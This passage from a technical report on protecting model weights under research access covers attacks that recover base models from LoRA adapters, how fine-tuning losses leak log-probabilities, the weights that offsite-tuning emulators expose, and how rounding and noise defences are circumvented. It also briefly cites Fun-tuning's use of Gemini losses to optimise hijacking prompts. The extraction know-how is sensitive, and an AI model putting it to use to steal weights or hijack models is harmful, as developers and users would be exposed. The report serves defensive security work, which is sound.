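The attacker doesn't need to know the adapters' ranks, because the difference between two checkpoints has a rank no higher than the sum of their adapters' ranks. Horwitz and colleagues used these upper limits for pairs of checkpoints to estimate the ranks correctly in hundreds of combinations. The same check identifies a checkpoint from another base, because its difference from the others has full rank.

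The attack was tested on an image classifier (ViT), an image generator (Stable Diffusion 1.5) and a language model (Mistral-7B). The table shows the results converted to a typical error per weight.

| Model | Checkpoints | Adapter rank | Error of one fine-tuned checkpoint | Error of recovered base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT | 5 | 16 | 0.005 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 32 | 0.00035 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
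| Mistral-7B, trained on example answers | 12 | 64 | 0.000046 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, then trained on preferences | 8 | 64 | 0.000011 | 9.3 × 10⁻¹² |

These copies are exact for practical purposes. Rounding a weight of 0.01 to BF16 can change it by about 0.00003, thousands of times more than the recovery errors for Mistral. The Stable Diffusion adapters came from a public marketplace, so the attack works on adapters that weren't made for the experiment.

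The attack needs no training data and doesn't run the model. It recovered Mistral-7B in under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. A larger model has more and bigger matrices, but the attacker can still solve for them in parallel.

Higher ranks make recovery harder. With five ViT checkpoints, precision fell sharply when the rank rose from 16 to 32. Horwitz and colleagues expect later methods to need fewer checkpoints, so a developer shouldn't treat five or eight as a safe limit. They left recovery from fully fine-tuned models, whose changes needn't be low-rank, as an open problem. Returning such a model would still be no safer, because the caller would have all its weights.

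In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence against Spectral DeTuning. LoREnc is a later attempt at one, for models that run on users' devices. It moves the strongest components of the base model into the adapters, then keeps part of each adapter in secure hardware. When Ahn and colleagues tested LoREnc on Stable Diffusion, Spectral DeTuning's estimates stayed far from the true weights even with many adapters.

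Their other test is less convincing. An attacker fine-tuned the stripped model to repair it, and the researchers scored how well its pictures matched the prompts. The original model scored 0.267 and the stripped one 0.118. Fine-tuning on 100,000 samples raised the score to 0.231, recovering about three-quarters of the lost score. Ahn and colleagues claim only practical resistance, not cryptographic security.

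Informal ways of disguising weights have failed before. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) describes an attack on TaylorMLP, a scheme for releasing feed-forward weights in altered form. The attack took less than ten minutes on Llama-2-13B with an ordinary processor, and it cost no more than $0.22 on any model tested. A hosted interface can avoid this problem by never returning merged weights.

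### Losses as a source of log-probabilities

Each loss is a single number, so by the counting argument a caller would need at least 35 billion losses at 32 bits each to determine the reference model's weights. The output matrix is more exposed, because the loss for a training example with one target token is the negative of that token's log-probability.

Because the caller chooses the target, losses can supply log-probabilities that the ordinary endpoint withholds. Returning only the top 20 log-probabilities would then no longer protect an interface against the output-matrix attack. An attacker asking for one token at a time would need about 1.05 billion losses to recover the reference model's output matrix, or 67 million to find only the model's width. The losses would also have to be precise, and the weights would have to stay nearly fixed between them.

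A tiny learning rate keeps the weights fixed, much as tiny gradients did for Pasquini and colleagues' malicious client. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) found that the losses Google's Gemini service returned at this setting approximated log-probabilities. They used these losses to find prompts that hijack a model's behaviour, not to recover weights. The losses were noisy and shuffled, but they could approximately reconstruct the order.

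Labunets and colleagues told Google about the problem in November 2024. In April 2025, Google stopped allowing very small learning rates and required at least four examples per batch, so that callers could no longer match losses to individual inputs. The researchers warn that such limits also affect honest users, who need control over training and detailed feedback on its progress. A research interface could reduce the leak by reporting only averages over many steps.

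### Keeping adapters on the server or returning them

If the adapter stays on the server, the caller can learn only from the endpoint's outputs and the losses. The endpoint needs the same assessment as the original model's endpoint, because a tuned model that returns full logits leaks its output matrix just as easily.

Some researchers want to study the adapter itself to see what fine-tuning changed, which is harder if the file stays on the server. The server could run common analyses for them, such as comparing two adapters or measuring which layers changed most, and return a few numbers. It could also let researchers switch the adapter off in chosen layers and observe the effect. Researchers would still need the file for unusual analyses.

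Returning an ordinary adapter is a modest risk by comparison. The file is useless for running the model without the base, and it holds at most 0.3% as many numbers as the model. The developer can reduce the risk further by controlling how training works:

- The server picks A at random and starts B at zero. A caller who could upload a starting adapter could choose which parts of the gradient to read.
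- The server accepts only standard losses and requires many steps on large batches.
- The caller receives only the final adapter, because intermediate checkpoints expose individual steps.

The number of files matters as well. Under RAND's sample limit of 400 KB an hour, one rank-16 adapter would take 43 days to download. Researchers who need only small changes could adapt just the query and value matrices, as the original LoRA method did. That would reduce the file to 66 MB, which would take about a week to download under the same limit.

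Hosted training also requires researchers to send their data to the developer. Those who can't, such as hospital researchers working with patient records, would need another arrangement, like fine-tuning an emulator on their own machines.

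## Fine-tuning through a compressed copy of the model

Users can fine-tune on their own machines if the developer sends them part of the model. Xiao, Lin and Han (2023), in *Offsite-Tuning*, proposed a way to do this without sending all the weights:

1. The developer picks a few layers for the user to train, normally the first two and the last two.
2. The developer compresses the layers in between into an emulator and sends it to the user along with the true outer layers.
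3. The user trains the outer layers on private data. The emulator doesn't change, but it carries activations forward and gradients back, so the outer layers learn roughly what they would have learned inside the full model.
4. The user returns the trained layers, and the developer puts them back around the true middle.

Papers on offsite-tuning call the trainable layers "adapters", but they are complete transformer layers rather than thin LoRA matrices.

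Xiao and colleagues built the emulator by keeping evenly spaced layers from the middle of the model and dropping the other middle layers. For their smaller models, they also distilled the emulator, training its layers on general text to bring its output closer to that of the original middle layers.

The emulator has to resemble the middle of the model, which it replaces during fine-tuning. Suppose the true middle multiplies its input by 3, and the user trains one weight in front of the emulator so that an input of 1 gives 12. If the emulator multiplies by 2, the trained weight is 6, and the reassembled model gives 18. If the emulator multiplies by 2.9, the trained weight is 4.14 and the reassembled model gives 12.4, but the user has also learned the true multiplier almost exactly.

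### Three comparisons

Xiao and colleagues set three conditions for success. The reassembled model must outperform the untuned full model, or the training achieved nothing. It must also outperform the tuned emulator, or the user could just use the emulator without the developer. Finally, it should perform nearly as well as a fully fine-tuned model, so that the user loses little by working offsite.

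The comparison with the tuned emulator is the one that measures the developer's commercial protection, meaning how much the user still needs the full model. It does not measure how many weights have leaked. The table gives average accuracy on eight question-answering and sentence-completion tasks.

| Model | Layers sent | Untuned full model | Tuned emulator | Reassembled model | Fully fine-tuned |
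| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2-XL | 20 of 48 | 41.9% | 45.4% | 48.3% | 49.9% |
| OPT-1.3B | 12 of 24 | 42.5% | 46.6% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| OPT-6.7B | 22 of 32 | 48.4% | 35.6% | 53.0% | Not tested |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 16 of 30 | 46.0% | 42.0% | 52.1% | Not tested |

All four models meet the first two conditions. The gaps in the last two rows are larger partly because the emulators are cruder, as Xiao and colleagues lacked the computing power to distil them. Two image models with a billion weights each also passed, but the reassembled model never beat the tuned emulator by as much as one percentage point on any of six tasks, so few users would go back to the developer for the reassembled model.

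### Later ways to build the emulator

In *CRaSh*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2023) noticed that neighbouring layers in large models often produce similar activations. They grouped similar neighbours, kept one layer from each group, and ran it again in place of the layers they removed.

*ScaleOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) scores each layer's importance by trial and error. It repeatedly replaces half the layers with small networks and raises the scores of the layers it kept when the loss is lower than in other trials. The emulator keeps the more important layers and uses small networks in place of the rest. ScaleOT then deliberately weakens the emulator by replacing its attention matrices with low-rank approximations.

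In a follow-up, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, reason that an emulator has to supply good gradients to the outer layers but doesn't have to predict text well. They score a proposed change δ to the weights w by

‖(∂²ℓ/∂w²)·δ‖₁ − λ(∂ℓ/∂w)·δ,

where ℓ is the loss. The first term estimates how much the change would disturb the gradients. The second estimates how much it would raise the loss, which counts in its favour, and λ sets the balance. GradOT looks for the compression with the lowest score, using low-rank attention matrices and deleting feed-forward neurons.

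The next table compares the methods on the same eight tasks.

| Method | OPT-1.3B, tuned emulator | OPT-1.3B, reassembled | LLaMA-7B, tuned emulator | LLaMA-7B, reassembled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even layer dropping | 43.2% | 46.5% | Not reported | 55.3% |
| Even layer dropping, distilled | 46.6% | 49.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| CRaSh | 43.6% | 48.4% | 48.9% | 57.1% |
| ScaleOT | 46.2% | 49.9% | 49.8% | 58.2% |
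| GradOT | 45.0% | 49.8% | 52.1% | 58.2% |

ScaleOT and GradOT report 54.1% for even layer dropping on LLaMA-7B. CRaSh reports the same scores except on one task, where its figure is ten points higher. The two later papers probably contain a copying error that makes their improvement look larger.

GradOT ties with CRaSh for the widest gap between emulator and reassembled model on OPT-1.3B, at 4.8 points. On LLaMA-7B, GradOT's gap is the narrowest of the three later methods, at 6.1 points compared with more than 8 for the other two. A developer therefore can't assume that a gap measured on one model will hold for another.

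*FedProxy* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a method for several users who train a model together, drops the division into trainable layers and a frozen emulator. The server keeps the layers that most change the direction of the residual stream, and users train LoRA adapters on all of them. The server then copies the updated layers over the originals. With half of LLaMA2-7B's layers, the reassembled model averaged 69.9% on a different set of eight tasks, compared with 53.0% for a multi-user version of offsite-tuning and 77.2% for full fine-tuning.

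However, FedProxy fails the protection test on half of those tasks. On four tests of language understanding, the tuned half-size copy scored 86.0% and the reassembled model only 80.4%. With Mistral-7B, the scores were 85.6% and 84.5%. A user who cared about these tasks would do better to keep the copy. Fan and colleagues describe their protection as less direct exposure of the model, without any formal guarantee.

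### How much of the reference model the user would hold

Calling the emulator a lossy copy understates the leak. If the developer builds it by dropping layers and doesn't distil it, every remaining layer is an exact copy of the original. The user also needs the embedding matrix to read text and the output matrix to compute a loss. For the reference model, the weights handed over unchanged would be:

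| What the developer sends | Exact weights | Share of the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four outer layers, embedding and output matrices | 5.5 billion | 7.8% |
| The same, plus 26 of the 76 middle layers | 27.8 billion | 39% |
| Half the layers, as in FedProxy | 36.3 billion | 51% |
| The same proportion of layers as for OPT-6.7B | 49.2 billion | 70% |
| GradOT with its settings for 7B models | 48.4 billion | 69% |

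GradOT's count is high because deleting some neurons leaves the weights of the others unchanged. The user would also get approximate attention matrices for the middle layers. Distillation changes the emulator's weights, but it starts from the model's true weights, so the result may still be close to them.

Even the first row breaks RAND's SL3 rule against reading any copy of the weights directly. At 16 bits per weight, that row comes to 11 GB, about three times what could leave in a year under RAND's sample limit. Xiao and colleagues showed that users can train LoRA adapters inside the outer layers and return far fewer numbers, but this doesn't reduce the leak, because the developer has already sent the layers.

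Offering emulators in several sizes makes the leak worse. Suppose one emulator contains every third layer of the reference model's 76 middle layers, or 26 layers, and another contains every fifth, or 16. Only six layers are in both, so two users who combine their emulators hold 36 of the 76. A developer should choose one set of layers for each model and build every emulator from it.

### Good emulators and safe ones

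The distillation results show the conflict most directly. Distilling GPT-2-XL's emulator lowered the reassembled model's perplexity from 19.7 to 14.9 and the tuned emulator's from 30.5 to 17.6. The user got a better final model, but the gap between the two, which protects the developer, shrank from 10.8 to 2.7. Xiao and colleagues also made emulators by rounding the weights or removing the smallest ones, and found no significant gap.

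Weakening an emulator also lowers the full model's performance after tuning. ScaleOT's reassembled LLaMA-7B scored 61.2% before the researchers made the emulator's attention matrices low-rank and 58.2% afterwards. Sending fewer layers involves the same trade-off. In Zhang and colleagues' CRaSh experiments on OPT-6.7B, matching full fine-tuning required 50% to 60% of the layers, although sending only six of the 32 still improved the full model. Six of 32 layers would be equivalent to 15 layers of the reference model, or 21% of its weights with the embedding and output matrices included.

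An emulator's poor score before tuning is weak evidence that it protects the full model. On OPT-1.3B, ScaleOT's low-rank step cut the untuned emulator's average score from 41.2% to 32.6%, but after tuning, the emulators with and without that step differed by only 0.9 points. Fan and colleagues cite the 37.3% their half-size model scored before tuning as evidence of protection, but tuning raised its score to 64.3%, above the untuned full model's 50.5%.

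### Whether the tuned emulator is worth keeping

The user already has the tuned emulator on their machine, so they don't have to steal it. None of Xiao and colleagues' three conditions compares it with the untuned full model, which the user could otherwise query. On OPT-1.3B, the tuned emulator outperforms the untuned full model with every method in the table.

The advantage is less clear for larger models. GradOT's tuned emulator of LLaMA-7B averages 52.1%, compared with 49.8% for the untuned model. But that lead depends on one task, WebQuestions, where the emulator scores 29.6% and the untuned model scores zero. Without that task, the untuned model averages 56.9% and the emulator 55.3%. Tuning probably taught the emulator what kind of answer WebQuestions expects rather than restoring the full model's general ability.

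For a hospital with one narrow task, the emulator may still be good enough. Its value to a thief depends on what other models are available, and these experiments don't compare emulators with open models of the same size. A developer should make that comparison on the user's kind of task. If an open model does as well after tuning, the emulator lets the user do little that they couldn't already do, though it still exposes true weights.

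### Evidence on rebuilding the full model

Xiao and colleagues left the question of whether a user could reconstruct the full model to future research. The files alone can't determine the missing layers exactly, by the counting argument, unless those layers are largely redundant. But a thief only needs replacements that work, and could train new layers to take the place of the missing ones.

In the CRaSh paper, Zhang and colleagues consider repeating the remaining layers the most effective way to reconstruct a model. They are reassured that their tuned emulators of the two larger models score below the untuned originals, but the averages are very close, at 48.2% against 48.4% for OPT-6.7B and 48.9% against 49.8% for LLaMA-7B. Xiao and colleagues' emulator of OPT-6.7B had the same number of layers but scored only 35.6%, so most of its apparent protection came from how they built or tuned it.

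This was also a weak attack. The researchers trained four layers on task data, whereas a thief could train every layer on billions of tokens of general text. Work on pruning, which shrinks models by removing weights, suggests that such repairs can help. *MINI-LLM* (2024) treats LoRA training as a standard way to recover performance lost to pruning. Brown and colleagues' repaired copies are weaker evidence, because they contained a compressed version of every layer.

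The risk grows if the user can also query the reassembled model. The user knows the outer layers, so they can compute the exact input to the hidden middle for any prompt. If the endpoint returns full logits, they can also solve for the final hidden activation without the unknown matrix G. They could then train the emulator to reproduce the endpoint's answers, which would give them a much better start than ordinary distillation.

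The closest recent evidence comes from other private fine-tuning systems. *VeilTune* (2026) describes attacks on three systems that hide the developer's model from the user, one through split learning and two through cryptography. In each, the user still sees hidden activations or logits that depend on the developer's adapter, and can train a copy of the adapter to match them. Offsite-tuning doesn't reveal these values during training, because training doesn't use the full model, but an endpoint would return them afterwards.

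An assessor should therefore treat sending an emulator as releasing a smaller model. Whether it also amounts to read access depends on how much retraining a thief would need to repair the emulator, which a developer can measure by trying the repair before sending it.

### Sending a smaller or unrelated model

Experiments on the reference model suggest that a much smaller copy can be enough for fine-tuning. In *Train Small, Infer Large*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compressed Llama 3.1 70B to save memory, not to protect its weights. They pruned the model, retrained it briefly on general text and rounded the remaining weights to 4 bits, which made it 15.8 times smaller. Adapters trained on this copy improved the full model once the researchers padded them with zeros to fit. Adapters trained on a similar copy of LLaMA-2-70B raised the full model's score on GSM8K from 52% to 57%.

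The compressed copy of the reference model would take up about 9 GB, less than the four outer layers together with the embedding and output matrices. But that is also close to the 10 GB planning figure for a damaged but usable copy, so the compressed copy isn't clearly safe. Zhang and colleagues didn't test how well a thief could repair it.

Fan and colleagues compared FedProxy with proxy-tuning, which runs a tuned small model alongside the full one to adjust each prediction. Proxy-tuning did better on language understanding and worse on question answering, and it needs more computation for every answer. But a developer could send the user a separately trained small model with the same vocabulary, so the user would receive none of the large model's weights.

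## Choosing rounding and noise

A developer can keep returning a value but make it less exact by rounding it or adding noise. Callers get around rounding and noise in different ways, and a perturbation that stops one recovery method may barely slow another.

### How noise averages away

Suppose the server adds fresh random noise of typical size σ to every number it returns. A caller who requests the same number n times and averages the answers reduces the typical error to σ/√n. If σ is 0.1, the error falls to 0.01 after 100 requests and to 0.001 after 10,000.

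A caller who is solving for a matrix doesn't need repeats, because least squares averages over different tokens. Take a matrix with d inputs that vary evenly in every direction. If the noise on the outputs is a fraction ρ of their typical size, then after n tokens the typical error in each weight, as a fraction of a typical weight, is about

ρ·√(d / (n − d)).

For a matrix in the reference model with 8,192 inputs, this gives:

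| Noise, as a share of the outputs | Error after 16,384 tokens | After 90,112 tokens | After 827,392 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 3.2% | 1% |
| 100% | 100% | 32% | 10% |

Carlini and colleagues note that storing weights in 4 bits generally has little effect on a model's performance, so the error it introduces is a rough guide to how much a thief could accept. If 16 evenly spaced levels cover three standard deviations on either side of zero, rounding to the nearest level causes a typical error of about 11% of a typical weight. Noise of 10% is therefore almost no protection. Noise as large as the outputs is an obstacle, because a thief would need readings for 827,392 tokens, or 27 GB, to recover a 134 MB matrix. But it would also ruin most individual measurements, so noise is mainly useful for making a cap on output more effective.

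Noise added to a matrix's inputs causes an error in the caller's estimate of the weights that more data doesn't remove. Suppose a weight of 2 multiplies inputs with a variance of 1, and the server adds noise with a variance of 0.25 to the inputs it returns. As the caller collects more tokens, the least-squares estimate approaches 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6. A caller who knows the noise variance can correct this by multiplying by 1.25. A similar correction works for a whole matrix, but it needs many more tokens in directions where the true inputs vary less than the noise.

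The server can make repeated requests useless by computing the noise from a secret key and the exact request, so that the same request always gets the same noise, whichever account sends it. Carlini and colleagues tested this type of noise on logits. This noise also lets researchers reproduce each other's results. However, a caller solving for a matrix sends different prompts anyway, and each gets its own noise, so the errors in the table stay the same.

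Noise works much better against attacks that estimate slopes from tiny steps. If each answer has noise of 0.01, the difference between two answers has a typical error of 0.014. The attack divides that difference by the step size, so with a step of 0.001 the slope has a typical error of 14.

### Rounding and the inputs that defeat it

Rounding isn't random, so repeating a request reveals nothing new, but a caller who can choose the inputs can learn more by varying them. Suppose a service computes 0.3x and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. At x = 1 it always returns 0. At x = 1,000 it returns 300, which puts the slope within 0.0005 of 0.3. The caller could also search for the input at which the answer changes from 0 to 1. This happens when 0.3x reaches 0.5, at about x = 1.667, and dividing 0.5 by 1.667 gives a slope of about 0.3.

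Rounding up or down at random is worse for the developer than always rounding to the nearest value if callers can repeat requests. If a server rounds 0.3 up to 1 in 30% of its answers and down to 0 in the rest, a caller can estimate the 0.3 to within about 0.005 by averaging 10,000 answers.

Rounding is one of the oldest proposed defences. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues recovered simple classifiers by solving equations based on their confidence scores. Rounding the scores to four or five decimal places did not affect the attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still did much better than an attack that used only labels.

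*Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a 2026 MIT course project by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, tested rounding against the attack that Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov published in 2020. That attack relies on output differences as small as 10⁻¹¹ to find the bends in a ReLU network. It recovered eight of nine networks from unrounded outputs and none from outputs rounded to multiples of 2⁻³¹.

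They then designed an attack for rounded outputs. It takes the largest step that doesn't seem to cross a bend, rather than the smallest possible step, and counts how many rounding levels the output passes. If the rounding interval is s and the inputs lie a distance R on either side of a point, the error in the slope is at most s/(2R). The attacker estimates slopes at many points along random lines and uses the changes in slope to find the neurons' weights, as in the original attack.

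| Outputs rounded to multiples of | Average change in output | Original attack | Adapted attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2⁻³¹ | 10⁻¹⁰ of its size | 0 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| 2⁻¹⁷ | Not reported | Not tested | 5 of 6 |
| 2⁻¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| 2⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

The adapted attack targeted networks with one hidden layer of 10 or 20 neurons. A copy counted as a success if its average error was less than half the average output, which is a lenient test. At 2⁻³¹, the best copies were off by about 0.01%.

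Noman and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their conclusions that 2⁻¹⁵ is close to the true safe setting and that 2⁻⁷ is safe. One attack succeeded at 2⁻¹⁵. In a single trial on a network with two hidden layers, the copy's error was 11% at 2⁻⁷, about the same as at 2⁻³¹.

Coarse rounding stopped most of these attacks because a step long enough to pass many rounding levels also crossed a bend. A weight matrix has no bends, so a caller who can write its inputs and read its outputs can make the step as long as the interface allows, and no threshold of this kind protects the matrix. Rounding to a fixed number of significant digits, as 16-bit formats do, is better for such values because the error grows with the output, so the caller can't gain precision by sending larger inputs. The caller can still reduce the error by averaging over varied inputs.

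### Low precision inside the model

Noman and colleagues rounded only the final answer, but a model that computes in low precision rounds at every operation, and the resulting errors can hide the bends. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, measured this on networks with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons. When they searched trained networks for places where exactly one neuron switched, 99% of attempts gave usable data in 64-bit arithmetic, 97% in 32-bit and 1.1% in 16-bit.

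The improved method combines all of a network's outputs, because when one neuron switches, the slopes of all the outputs change in proportion to the same weights. In 32-bit arithmetic, this reduced the largest error in a trained neuron's weights and bias from 0.004 to 0.0008, with the weights scaled to a total length of 1. Longer steps helped in 64-bit arithmetic but raised the error to about 0.05 in 32-bit arithmetic, because 44% of the steps that passed the attack's check had crossed a bend. At 16 bits, no method recovered the weights of trained neurons well.

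Errors also build up from layer to layer, but this isn't a reliable protection. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* describes a refinement step that doubles the number of correct bits in the layers already recovered, up to the limits of the arithmetic.

Zheng and colleagues copied a transformer layer to within 1% in BF16, so 16-bit arithmetic isn't a general defence either. Rounding may still hide the exact stored numbers. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), which tries to read weights from a chip's power use, finds that neighbouring candidates for a weight often give identical sums after rounding. A thief who can't tell two neighbouring values apart can still use either one.

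### When the interface returns only a label

Returning only a classifier's top label is the most extreme form of rounding. It hides less than it seems to, because a caller can still locate the boundary between two labels as precisely as the inputs allow. A caller can repeatedly halve the interval between two inputs with different labels, narrowing it to about a millionth of its original length in 20 queries.

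In a ReLU network, the boundary between two labels consists of flat pieces that meet at bends, where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker collects many bends, works out which ones belong to the same neuron and solves for that neuron's weights up to a constant factor. The attacker then finds which side of the bend the neuron is active on and moves on to the next layer.

In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and others published the first label-only attack whose running time is polynomial in the network's size. Their experiments on trained networks relied partly on access to the true weights. They also did not match all of the roughly one million bends with each other, which they estimated would take weeks.

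Ito and colleagues challenged the claim that the attack always runs in polynomial time. A neuron that is almost always active produces almost no bends, but the attack needs its weights to continue. Finding an input that switches such a neuron off becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper. They proposed recovering the missing weights from their effects on later layers instead.

Two papers made the attack more practical. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, matched 2,000 bends in about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the earlier method. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, found a way to tell on which side a neuron is active without new queries. The neuron's weights affect the direction of the label boundary only on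 its active side, so the angle between the weights and that direction varies more there. With 50 bends per neuron, the method identified the active side correctly for 506 of 510 neurons in a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons each.

| Attack | Trained network | What the attacker sees | Recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Four hidden layers of 64 | Labels | Weights up to a factor for two layers and 26 neurons of the third |
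| Chen and colleagues | Three hidden layers of 256 and one of 64 | Labels, and true gradients for finding bends | Weights up to a factor for the first layer and 238 of 256 neurons in the second |
| Ito and colleagues | Four or six hidden layers of 16 | Labels | A complete copy that gives the same label on over 98% of random inputs |

When the interface returns only labels, the attack needs many queries. In the first network in the table, extracting the second hidden layer took 1.8 billion queries, or about 440,000 for each weight and bias. A cap on queries would therefore do more to stop these attacks than hiding the scores.

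None of them applies directly to a language model's smooth feed-forward blocks. The output matrix is easier to attack if callers can set the final normalised vector, even when the interface returns only the most likely token. The top token changes from i to j where their logits are equal. This boundary is flat and perpendicular to the difference between the two tokens' rows of the matrix, and each point on it gives one equation. At 15 queries per point, recovering the reference model's output matrix would take about 16 billion queries.

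### Changing the model instead of the answers

Some defences alter the model. Carlini and colleagues disguised the width of GPT-2 Small by adding columns to its output matrix at right angles to the real ones, and multiplying the new columns by random numbers each time the model ran. The columns were small enough to leave the predictions almost unchanged but large enough to look real. The model appeared to be 1,024 wide instead of 768.

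If the random numbers change each time, a caller can remove the false width by repeating a prompt. Take the earlier model with three tokens and a single real column, (1, 2, −3), and add a false column (5, −4, −1). Without the false column, a prompt with hidden value 2 would give (2, 4, −6). With random numbers of 0.01 and −0.02, two requests return (2.05, 3.96, −6.01) and (1.90, 4.08, −5.98). The difference is (0.15, −0.12, −0.03), which is 0.03 times the false column. A caller who finds all the false columns this way can subtract their effect. The developer could prevent this by computing the random numbers from the prompt and a secret key. Even so, false width is pointless on an interface that also returns the residual stream, because the number of entries in the residual stream reveals the true width.

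Carlini and colleagues also considered splitting the output layer into two layers, with a nonlinear function between them and an intermediate dimension larger than the vocabulary. This would leave no drop in rank to detect. For the reference model, the second layer alone would need more than 16 billion weights, almost a quarter of the model's current size.

TraintoDefend, which Kurian and Aysu published in 2025, builds the protection into training. It adds a penalty to the loss:

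λ·Σ ‖Wᵢ − Wⱼ‖²,

where Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the incoming weights of two neurons in the same layer, the sum covers selected pairs, and λ sets the strength. The aim was to make similar neurons switch together, so that an attacker would see their combined effect instead of one neuron's weights. According to AlphaGalileo's *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI*, the penalty changed accuracy by less than 1%. Networks that had previously fallen in under four hours withstood attacks lasting days.

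*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) showed that the defence had worked for a different reason from the one its designers gave. Wu and colleagues examined the neurons around each bend that the attack had found in six protected networks. With steps of up to about 0.00003, no step switched two first-layer neurons at once. The attack measured individual neurons correctly but then mixed them up, because it treated two measurements as the same neuron if about 10 of their 784 weights matched. This rule merged every first-layer neuron in the four protected networks where they checked the grouping.

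Their replacement rule finds the single factor that best aligns all the weights, then checks how much difference remains. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 3, 9) match in three places out of four, but the best factor still leaves a difference of 35%, so the new rule treats them as different. The biases must also agree under the same factor. This one change raised recovery of the protected first layer from 0% to 100% in all six networks, with relative errors of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷. Wu and colleagues didn't extract the later layers, but the designers had recommended protecting only the first.

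### How much precision researchers need

Researchers gain little from digits that the model's own arithmetic doesn't produce reliably. If the model computes in BF16, they lose almost nothing when its activations are returned in BF16. Storing weights in 8 or 4 bits has only a small effect on performance, which suggests that even coarser numbers would largely preserve a model's overall behaviour. This is only indirect evidence about interpretability, because an analysis may depend on differences too small to affect a benchmark score.

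Evaluations that average over many tokens need the least precision. Rounding a log-probability to the nearest 0.01 changes the corresponding probability by at most 0.5%. Over 1,000 tokens the errors mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.0001 in the average. Rounding at this level therefore has very little effect on these evaluations, but it also gives the output matrix little protection. If typical output weights are 0.02, typical entries of the final hidden vector are 1, and the hidden vectors vary evenly in all directions, then rounding 16,384 full answers to 0.01 creates false singular values of up to about 1.4, while the smallest real one is about 200. Real hidden vectors vary less evenly, so rounding would hide some weak directions but leave the strong ones visible.

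Experiments that overwrite an activation need more precision because they compare two runs that may differ only slightly. If each answer has independent noise of 0.01, an effect of 0.005 can't be detected in a single comparison. The server could compute the difference at full precision and round the result to a fixed interval. Rounding it to a fixed number of significant digits would be a mistake, because a caller could read tiny differences very precisely. Moderate noise is probably acceptable in gradients used to rank parts of a network, since the ranking depends mainly on the largest values.

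A developer can check these guesses by running a set of typical analyses on exact and perturbed values and comparing the conclusions a researcher would reach, such as which ten attention heads rank as most important. The developer can then choose the largest perturbation that leaves nearly all the conclusions unchanged.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

TraintoDefend and output rounding both looked secure because the first tests used an attack designed for an undefended model. A useful test gives the attacker everything except the weights and any secret key, including the rounding interval, the size of the noise and the training penalty. Wu and colleagues' and Noman and colleagues' methods suggest the following procedure:

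1. Run the attack on the undefended model. If it fails there too, its failure on the defended model proves nothing.
2. Find the step at which the defence stops the attack. Wu and colleagues used the true weights to check each step, which a developer can also do.
3. Redesign that step. Against noise, average over repeats and varied prompts. Against rounding, use larger inputs or search for the points where the answer changes.
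4. Vary the strength of the defence and the number of queries separately. On a network with 40 neurons, Noman and colleagues' attack used 31.5 million queries at 2⁻¹⁵, four times as many as at 2⁻³¹, and still failed, so more queries alone were unlikely to rescue it.
5. Compare the recovered weights with the true ones as well as the outputs.

If the redesigned attack still fails, the developer has evidence only that the defense resists that attack. The least-squares formula gives a firmer basis for choosing how much noise to add to values next to a weight matrix, because it predicts how many answers a caller would need to estimate the matrix to within a given error. Developers have no comparable formula for rounding or training penalties, so they should allow a wide margin.

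## Setting query budgets and limiting what is returned

A caller can easily get around a budget on requests. In the logit attack by Carlini and colleagues, one request can return logits at many positions, so the caller needs far fewer requests to collect the same number of logits. The server should instead count every number it returns against the budget, and count a 32-bit number as two 16-bit ones.

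### A worked budget

At the planning figure of 1.15 bits per weight, a damaged but usable copy of the reference model takes up 10.1 GB. A budget of a tenth of that is 1.01 GB, or 507 million 16-bit numbers. The choice of a tenth is a judgement, but it would still give enough protection if better compression shrank a usable copy to 0.115 bits per weight, which is close to the unproven 160-to-1 ratio from Brown and colleagues.

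A caller could still use the whole budget on a few matrices. Reading the inputs and outputs of one layer's key matrix for 8,192 tokens takes 75.5 million numbers, only 15% of the budget. The developer can prevent this by applying a multiplier to the count of numbers read at hook points beside a matrix. With a multiplier of 10, those readings count as 755 million numbers, which exceeds the budget. If the caller can write the inputs, the server only has to return the outputs, which are 8.4 million numbers, so the multiplier has to be above 60.

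| What the caller receives | Multiplier | Charge per token | Tokens the budget covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stream after one layer | 1 | 8,192 | 62,000 |
| Full logits | 1 | 128,256 | 3,950 |
| Stream after every layer | 1 | 655,360 | 774 |
| Input and output of one key matrix | 10 | 92,160 | 5,500 |
| Output of one key matrix, input written by the caller | 100 | 102,400 | 4,950 |

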